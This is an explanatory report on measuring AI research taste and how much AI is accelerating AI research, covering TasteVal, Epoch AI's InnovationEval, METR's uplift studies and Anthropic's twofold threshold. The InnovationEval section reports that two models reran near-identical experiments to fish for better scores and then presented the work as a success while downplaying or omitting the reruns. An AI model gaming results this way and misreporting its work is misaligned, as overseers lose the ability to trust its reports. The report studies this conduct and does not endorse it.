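| Choosing a problem | Deciding that mistakes in long calculations deserve a month of computing time | Let people and AI each pick a problem, pursue both, and compare the value of the results |
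| Predicting which experiment will work | Backing the shortage of examples over the flawed reward | Record a prediction, then run both experiments |
| Knowing when to stop | Dropping the extra examples if early runs show no gain | Measure how much of a fixed budget goes on dead ends |
| Judging whether a result is real | Distrusting the good score | Mix lucky results with real ones and count how many the researcher catches |

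Researchers have run fairly direct tests of the last three. There is much less evidence on choosing a problem, because the results can take years to appear and people disagree about their value.

### One afternoon's decision

Suppose the arithmetic project has 30 tasks and AI does 29 of them as well as a person. The researcher spends an afternoon on the remaining task, choosing which of the two explanations to test. She chooses correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Over ten such projects with equally good code and analysis, her choices would produce eight useful results instead of five, a 60% increase in the team's useful output.

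On a task list, the researcher's choice is one of thirty entries, so AI's share of the work is 97% however well she chooses. Narrower entries, like those under "Decide" in Epoch AI's list, would show which choices people still make, but the automation level assigned to each entry doesn't measure whether those choices are good. Counting the words in the agents' output doesn't help either, because planning accounts for few of them, as it does at OpenAI.

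A benchmark doesn't measure the choice because its designer sets the goal in advance. Even if the goal is broad enough to let the agent choose between the two explanations, the designer has already decided that long calculations are worth a month of chip time.

### Choosing experiments for someone else to run

Most research benchmarks also mix taste with coding skill, because an agent that picks a good experiment but writes faulty code gets a low score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. A "Researcher", either a person or an AI model, describes each experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single AI chip and reports back. The Researcher decides what to try next, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist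 malicious prompts.

Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks under the same conditions. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by the computing it saves. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay.

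This is strong evidence that AI can do more than carry out experiments that people have designed. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

But a small improvement in the result can produce a large saving in computing. Scores tend to flatten late in a run, so if an expert spends the last 20 hours on a 5% gain, a model that is 5% better than the expert at the halfway point gets a multiplier of 2. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores and ignored the time taken, the models' performance doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

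They also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None contained a component missing from the existing literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the result doesn't show that models can't invent anything. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published components, 20% tuned an existing recipe, and 8% modified a component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method. AI labels of novelty are also unreliable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the evaluation set-up can produce very different verdicts.

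TasteVal gives Researchers a clear score to aim for, which real projects often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and practice data in four of the tasks, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by 51% and 60%. With so few tasks, both drops could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted this harder version. Still, the figure of 2.3 probably overstates how well Opus 5.5 would choose experiments inside a frontier company.

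### Predicting the result

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models can make such predictions. The models read descriptions of two ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers.

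Later work has tried to train models in this skill. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected pairs of competing ideas with known winners from public leaderboards and trained small models to pick the winner. This is a practical way to turn past research into feedback. But published ideas on a leaderboard have usually worked reasonably well, whereas many of the ideas a researcher chooses among won't work at all.

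TasteVal includes a newer test with 1,173 experiments proposed during its own runs, including some that failed to improve on earlier ones. Models saw the earlier experiments and their scores, and had to predict the next score. The error is divided by the usual change between experiments, so a prediction that is off by 5 points when scores usually move by 10 has an error of 0.5. Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.61. Random variation in training makes an error below about 0.21 impossible.

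The best models have closed about half of that gap, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Their forecasts have therefore improved much more slowly than their multipliers, probably because a Researcher in TasteVal can recover from a bad guess by seeing the result and trying something else. That works when an experiment takes an hour, but a training run that occupies thousands of chips for a month requires a good forecast.

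### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval covers the whole research process, from thinking of a method to analysing the results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip used for an hour). The models had to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing method, without internet access.

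The standard for comparison was a recent paper that neither model had seen. It introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The agents had to find a technique that brought a similar improvement, but it didn't have to be SDPO.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and excluded improvements that came from breaking the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

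Both models nevertheless presented their work as a success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out.

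Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating, but the records show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. A company using such agents would need people to check every claimed improvement, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

Further trials help separate having an idea from carrying it out. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without identifying it as SDPO. Fable 5.1 began to implement it but stopped after several experiments with negative results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of the three models matched the original result.

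Models that had the idea still fell short, so missing it was only part of the problem. But this doesn't fully separate taste from execution. Fable 5.1 may have written faulty code, which would be a failure of execution, or it may have written good code and misjudged what the first poor results meant, which would be a failure of taste. A third trial, in which a skilled engineer carries out the agent's instructions, would help to distinguish the two.

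The results of InnovationEval and TasteVal appear to conflict about how good AI is at research because the two evaluations reward different things. A Researcher can do well in TasteVal by combining and tuning known methods, as the experts did. InnovationEval compares agents' results with those of one unusually successful idea, which agents would be unlikely to match by tuning alone.

A comparison with one paper also doesn't show how people would have done on the same task. Epoch AI chose SDPO knowing that it worked, while most attempts to invent a training method never lead to a successful paper. A typical team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have achieved less than 15% of the gains. Epoch AI could test this by giving the same budget to researchers who have not read the paper. It would need to repeat the comparison with many more papers to learn whether the result holds for other areas of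 AI research, or whether SDPO is unusually hard to match.

Owen and Bye plan to expand the test and repeat it. They will need new papers each time, because newer models' training data will include the old ones. They should also run an older model on the new papers so that the scores stay comparable.

### Giving up and holding on

Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes how researchers at Princeton University tried a different way of grading open-ended work. They gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 of credits for each question. The papers' authors then graded its work, giving it 2 out of 6 for one project and 1 for the other.

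The system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days and caught some of its own fabricated claims. But it settled on hypotheses too early and rarely went back when a method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and left much of its available time and compute unused. As the results got worse, it narrowed its conclusions until they meant little.

The graders had already worked on the questions, so they could spot weaknesses that a busy reviewer would miss, though they may also have preferred their own approach. One outside expert thought stricter software around the model would solve some of the problems. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the test, thinks full automation of open-ended research is a long way off.

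The Princeton system held on to bad hypotheses for too long, while Fable 5.1 dropped a method that was known to work. Telling agents to be more persistent would help Fable 5.1 but make the Princeton system worse. *InnovatorBench* also found impatience and poor use of resources when it tested older models such as GPT-5 on AI research tasks.

Agents may make better decisions about when to stop if they commit to them in advance. In one TasteVal experiment, the software made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, and the model then often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would cancel a run. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, but the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no improvement.

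Judging whether a result is real is probably the easiest part of taste to test, because evaluators can check the answer by repeating the experiment many times. In the TasteVal records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random starting values, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. A benchmark could measure this skill directly by giving agents a hundred apparent improvements, half of them due to chance, and a limited budget for checking them.

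### Claude's next step

To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in its own researchers' real sessions from January to March 2026 when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

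The improvement is encouraging, but the 64% covers only moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so it doesn't show that Claude usually chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Claude would win more than half of all comparisons only if over two thirds of the researchers' choices were poor.

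The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried Claude's suggestion. An alternative can look good next to a known failure and still fail when tried. Anthropic could run both next steps in a sample of cases, at least where the experiments need little time and compute.

In Anthropic's April project on supervising stronger models, the parallel agents did carry out their own ideas, using about $18,000 of computing. If the two human researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had about ten times as many hours. The project therefore can't show whether the agents closed more of the gap by choosing better experiments or by running more of them. The distinction may not matter to a company that can afford the extra attempts, as long as the score is reliable.

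### Who picks the question?

The choice of a research problem is hard to score, even with hindsight. *TastyBench* (2025) measured the value of papers by how quickly they gather citations, and found that frontier models were bad at predicting this rate. *TastyBench* also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure, since a paper can become popular because its topic is fashionable or its software is convenient.

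*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), a November test from political economy, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. A leading scholar is a demanding standard, and the result may not carry over to AI research. Still, it suggests that a good score for designing experiments is a poor substitute for testing how well a model chooses questions.

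OpenAI's November study of academic scientists shows how people divide this work with AI. Liao and colleagues found that 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (智东西, 2026) explains that this means sending at least three messages about ideas during the study. In about 36% of such messages, the scientist asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea, in about 35% the scientist supplied a specific question, and in about 23% ChatGPT had to propose the question. About 6% fit none of these groups.

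According to Liao and colleagues, scientists often ask AI what to investigate when they are exploring broad directions, but usually supply the idea themselves once they are developing a specific question. AI can therefore influence which problems a scientist considers even if she makes the final choice, and a task list that records only who decided would omit this influence.

The study doesn't show whether the ideas were good. Liao told reporters that it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas reach final papers (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). The same article quotes Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, who worries that AI may lead scientists to concentrate on the same popular topics. A test that scores suggestions one at a time would miss this problem, because it would give a good suggestion full marks each time even if a thousand researchers received it and most of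 them would do better to ignore it.

### Will taste remain a bottleneck?

One argument that taste will remain a bottleneck is that it gets little feedback. A company can run thousands of small experiments in a week, but it may take a year to learn whether a whole research direction was worth pursuing, and it never learns what the rejected direction would have produced. Models improve fastest when they can practise and get a quick, reliable score. Anthropic accepts that more computing and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, although it considers a general stall in AI progress unlikely.

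The opposing view is that taste is an ability like any other and that models will learn it from feedback. Anthropic points out that models once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles but later became good at both. The trend in TasteVal and the rise from 51% to 64% in Anthropic's test fit this view, but both come from decisions made within a project that someone else had chosen.

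Forecasts depend heavily on whether AI's choice of research problems improves as fast as the parts of taste that Jaffe and Sherburn measured. When they put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the probability that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste improve at the same rate as the measured ones.

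A third possibility is that AI companies won't need much taste because they can run more experiments. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well.

But running more experiments also produces more false successes. Suppose that agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 10 work. If their test detects 80% of the good ideas but also passes 5% of the bad ones, they get 8 real successes and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of the apparent successes are real. If better taste raised the number of good ideas among the 1,000 to 100, 64% of the apparent successes would be real. Agents can remove most of the false successes by repeating the promising experiments, which is practical for small models but not for full-scale training runs.

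The three views predict different results, and researchers could test most of them within a year or two.

| View | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Taste is a lasting bottleneck | Models keep improving at designing experiments but not at choosing problems, and extra computing doesn't make up for it |
| Models learn taste from feedback | Models trained on the outcomes of past projects pick better new ones, including in areas where nobody can score the work quickly |
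| More experiments can replace taste | Agents that choose poorly but have ten times the budget match expert-led projects, and their results still hold in full-scale models |

Current evidence favours the second view for designing experiments, where the best model already beats experts on small problems. The evidence on choosing problems is too limited to favour any of the three views.

An AI company could run the most informative test itself. It could have research leads and an AI system each propose 20 projects, give each project the same computing budget, and assign the same agents to carry them out. Reviewers who don't know where each project came from could judge the results after six months. The company would have to use computing power on some projects its leads would have rejected, but it can't learn whether the leads would have been right to reject them without running them.

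## Does automating more tasks make AI progress faster?

Automating a task saves at most the time that task used to take, and the rest of the project takes as long as before. A company can therefore automate most of the tasks on its list and gain much less speed than you would expect from the number automated. Several formulas relate automation to speed, and METR and others have tried to measure the gain directly.

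### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, when he considered how much faster a program gets if only part of it can run on several processors at once. In the formula that bears his name, p is the share of the original time that the accelerated part took, and s is the factor by which that part gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 20 on code and 20 on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the same week's work takes 22.5 hours (20 + 20/8), a speed-up of 1.78. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the work would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.

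| Share of working time that AI accelerates | Speed-up if AI is 8 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 100 |

If AI completed automated tasks instantly, most of the speedup would come as the last few tasks were automated. If the automated share rose steadily from 50% to 99%, research could speed up modestly for years and then enormously within months. There would be no such jump if AI worked at eight times human speed. We can't tell which case applies from the automated share alone, because it doesn't include s, the speed of AI relative to humans.

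Amdahl's law also underlies a common objection to forecasts of explosive progress. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this objection to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their research very quickly. The essay calls AI 2027 the best-researched argument for short timelines, but forecasts that progress will take substantially longer.

### When cheap code changes the work

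Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. If code becomes easy to produce, she may write much more of it. For example, instead of working out which of fifty settings is likely to be best, she can have a program try all fifty.

Economists describe such choices with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

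output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. She still codes for 20 hours a week, but each hour now produces eight times as much code. With β at 0.5, eight times as much code and the same amount of other work give √8, or 2.83, times the output. The same AI gave her a speed-up of 1.78 under Amdahl's law. The speed-up is larger here because she now produces more code relative to her other work.

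The Cobb-Douglas function fixes how well code can make up for a shortage of other work. A more general function, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), lets this vary through a number called σ:

output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels. A workshop with 100 frames and 200 wheels can't build more bicycles by adding wheels. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so having more of one can largely make up for having less of the other. Code and judgement are complements if running more experiments doesn't help a team that misreads the results. They are substitutes if testing every idea works as well as thinking first about which ones to test.

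If AI makes coding g times as fast and the researcher divides her time in the best way, her uplift is:

uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

With σ at 0, this becomes Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas result. If coding took up half of her time at the start and is now eight times as fast, her uplift is 1.78 at σ = 0 but 4.5 at σ = 2. Nobody knows the right σ for AI research, so the uplift would be very uncertain even if we could measure perfectly how much AI speeds up coding.

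### Eight times as much code

In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa largely avoids this problem by starting from the amount of code people produce instead of their coding speed. Anthropic had reported that code output per person in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level. Kwa calculates the uplift this implies for a researcher who used to spend half her time coding, if AI helps only with coding. The table compares his results with the uplift from an eightfold increase in coding speed.

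| σ | Uplift if coding is 8 times as fast | Uplift if code output is 8 times as high | Coding speed-up that this output requires | Time then spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | Impossible | None is enough | Not applicable |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |

The uplift hardly changes in the third column because two effects cancel. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers move their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free many hours for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. The cancellation is almost exact at a 7.4-fold increase in output, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure.

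The calculation also gives evidence about σ. With perfect complements, a researcher who used to spend half her time coding could at most double her code output, however fast AI was, because extra code would be useless without more of her other work. An eightfold increase therefore counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible because they would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast. Anthropic could narrow the range further by recording the share of time its researchers now spend coding.

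The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa keeps it at 0.5 throughout, though he is quite uncertain about the value. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a researcher who used to spend 30% of her time coding has an uplift of 1.9, while one who spent 70% has an uplift of 4.3. Research engineers would therefore gain far more than research scientists, and the average uplift would depend on the mix of staff.

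Kwa also considers the possibility that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. In one version of his model, AI speeds up low-stakes code ninefold but high-stakes code only about twofold. The estimated uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, so this assumption alone does not bring it below 2.

Three other problems could affect these estimates. The first is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use it. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 and Kwa's estimates to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times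 the old level in early 2026 and later to 8 times.

Another problem is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how a project's tasks depend on each other and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. CES models already allow for extra code being less valuable, but people may produce more barely useful code than the models predict. This could greatly reduce the estimated uplift. If AI code were 1.83 times as long as hand-written code, and half of the output were worthless after adjusting for length, useful output would have risen only 2.2-fold and the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be about 1.5.

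The models also assume that researchers use their time well. Kwa thinks researchers may write more code partly because it has become fun. Company policy could also lead them to write more.

The calculation may also understate the uplift, because it counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, and he says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His note is a useful check on what the code figures could mean, but it relies on the assumption that a new line of code is roughly equivalent to an old one. Anthropic could test that assumption by having both people and AI shorten samples of old and new code without changing what the code does.

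### From uplift to acceleration

To turn uplift into acceleration, Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that also counts computing power:

pace of research = researcher speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the pace of AI progress by 1.77, and an uplift of about 3.5 doubles it. By the same formula, tripling computing power each year multiplies the pace by about 1.6, even if researchers get no uplift.

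Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a higher requirement by dividing the process into more steps. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each source contributed half of the old pace and only the methods improved faster, the methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra assumes they must improve two to three times as fast.

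Finding better methods requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the required uplift in researchers' speed is the square of the increase in pace, so researchers must work between four and nine times as fast. They also use up the easiest ideas sooner when progress speeds up. Cotra therefore guesses that maintaining a doubled pace after several months takes an uplift of about 10.

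She means that every researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and typing in each calendar day. Hiring nine more people per researcher would achieve much less, because they would have to divide and coordinate the work.

Estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace therefore range from 3.5 to about 10, even though the formulas are similar. If a survey found an uplift of 5, progress would have more than doubled under Kwa's assumptions, but probably not under Cotra's. To settle this, companies would need to publish how much their progress depends on experiments, in addition to measuring uplift better. They could estimate that dependence by, for instance, comparing teams with similar staff but different amounts of computing power.

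Delays can also limit how much automation speeds up progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines two. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but thinks companies may find ways around them, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. A task list measures only how much of the work AI does, so it would not show these delays or whether they are getting shorter.

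Better choices about which experiments to run would have a similar effect, so research taste could matter more than you would expect from its share of working hours.

### Timing people with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to allow AI on a random selection of tasks and forbid it on the rest. METR did this in 2025 with open-source developers working on real problems in their projects. On average, the developers took about 20% longer when allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

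The trial is good evidence about the tools of early 2025 and about how badly people can judge their own speed. It provides very little evidence about researchers at a frontier company in late 2026, who have far better models and have used agents every day for months. Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but in February METR (2026) explained that the design was becoming unreliable. Developers had come to expect so much from AI that those who used it most were probably missing from the data. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Suppose half of all developers work three times as fast with AI and the others 1.2 times as fast. If everyone in the first group refuses to take part because they might have to work without AI, the trial will measure a speedup of only 1.2 times.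 METR's result is therefore likely to be a lower bound on the speedup across all developers.

Some developers also told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI agents. A trial can measure how long an agent takes to build something compared with a person, but not the value of building something the person would have skipped.

METR has looked for ways to measure productivity gains that don't require anyone to give up AI. In the same month, Amy Deng examined 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code to see whether such records could put an upper limit on the gains. But a total based on estimates of how long each task would have taken by hand will include tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

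METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot of a better solution. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task much like the first problem in RE-Bench. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

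In this design, nobody has to work without AI, so heavy users have less reason to refuse, and everybody does the same task, so barely useful extra work cannot inflate the result. But the design measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI. Fable 5's uplift over working without AI would be 1.8 if Opus 4.6 had made people no faster, but 2.7 if Opus 4.6 had already made them 1.5 times as fast.

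A time ratio can also exaggerate a small improvement in the result, as in TasteVal. The task has an exact measure of success, so it suits AI better than most research does. METR would need to run the same comparison on a dozen varied tasks, including some that experts have to judge, before anyone could apply the 1.8 to a researcher's whole job.

### What researchers believe about their own speed

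Staff surveys are cheaper than trials and cover the whole job, so companies rely on them heavily. The uplift that staff report has risen quickly. In November 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. *wunan's Shortform* quotes METR's Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that these figures were inflated. By March 2026 the median in Anthropic's poll was 4, and Cotra mentions informal reports of about 12 from staff in the autumn.

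People outside the company gave much lower figures for early 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

Part of the gap may come from people interpreting the question differently. A Redwood Research post spells out a strict reading of a fourfold gain, in which Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post describes an uplift of that size as very unlikely. A researcher who answers "4" may instead mean that she finished four times as many coding tasks last week, or that the task she remembers best took a quarter of the usual time.

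To reduce this ambiguity, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value in a survey it published in May. Speed is the difference AI makes to how long tasks take. Value is what the respondent, the team or its leadership would find worthwhile. If AI lets a researcher make twenty charts in the time she used to need for two, she makes charts ten times as fast. But if her team needs only three, the value of her charts has risen by half at most. Companies should ask about value if they want to know about research progress, although value is harder to estimate than speed.

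Both questions still face the problem METR found in 2025, when developers misjudged even whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. The most useful test would give the same people both a survey and a timed trial. If staff who reported a fourfold uplift gained only a twofold one on measured work, a company could correct its later surveys accordingly, at least until its models or its staff's habits changed.

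METR criticised the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report. It also objected that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all the work itself. This objection matters for anyone using a task list, because a company in which AI leads a quarter of the work may already have dangerous acceleration if AI also makes people much faster at the rest.

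### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve instead of studying the researchers. METR did this in its November assessment of Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the measurements. The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

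Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR considers a wider range plausible and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

The result depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise an unchanged rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Including the newest internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is METR's figure. Outsiders who track released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

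When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would be a reason to lower the estimate for Anthropic.

The index is also limited because it covers well-specified tasks and many of its benchmarks are increasingly saturated. As with time horizons, equal gains on the index may not take equal effort, so the trend could steepen even if researchers worked at the same speed.

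METR's tentative figure for AI's share of the acceleration is 80%. One reading is that AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and other causes for about 0.2. On that reading, without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced its start in late 2025. New training methods are one possible factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of its measures, built from a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such conditions. Benchmark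 scores can therefore rise faster because of one new method, even if AI is not doing any more of the research.

The 80% figure is much harder for the public to check than the 1.9 figure. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, other evidence of acceleration, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and the details of possible bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see how thoroughly it searched or what it considered.

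METR disclosed two smaller problems, neither of which gives much reason to doubt the main estimate. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. A member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

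The estimate deserves more weight than any survey because METR based it on the models' performance rather than on how fast people felt they were working. It also fits Kwa's calculation reasonably well. His central uplift of 2.5 gives an acceleration of about 1.7 under Greenblatt's formula, and crediting AI with 80% of the extra pace gives about the same. The agreement is encouraging but weak, since the two figures cover different periods, and Cotra's assumptions would require a much higher uplift. She notes that her figure of 10 is close to the 12 that staff informally report, but that comparison is no stronger, because her model is rough and reports of that kind have misled METR before.

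The acceleration came before AI could do the most important work alone. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without people, though researchers described early signs that this could change soon. If the estimate is right, the pace of progress nearly doubled while Anthropic rated none of its measured work as fully autonomous (level 5), so anyone watching only for level 5 tasks would have missed the change.

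### The twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra paraphrases the July 2026 version, two conditions have to hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly the result of AI automating research, not of faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

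The company's statements have placed it steadily closer to this threshold. In April, its system card for Mythos Preview said the acceleration from AI was well short of a sustained doubling. In August, its risk report said that AI made research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed. Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating. By early November, the documents for its share sale warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

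The private version of the August report put the acceleration closer to the threshold of 2 than the public version did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the uncertainty is so large that the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only under a rule that uses 2 as a threshold.

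Cotra concludes from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her case is strong on the second condition, which requires only that the cause be plausible, and weaker on the first. METR's central figure is 1.9, slightly below 2, and it depends on the comparison period. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compares with March 2024 to October 2025. If the right earlier rate was 10% higher than METR's, the multiple falls to 1.7. If AI was already speeding up research during that period, the right earlier rate may have been lower, which would put the true multiple above 1.9.

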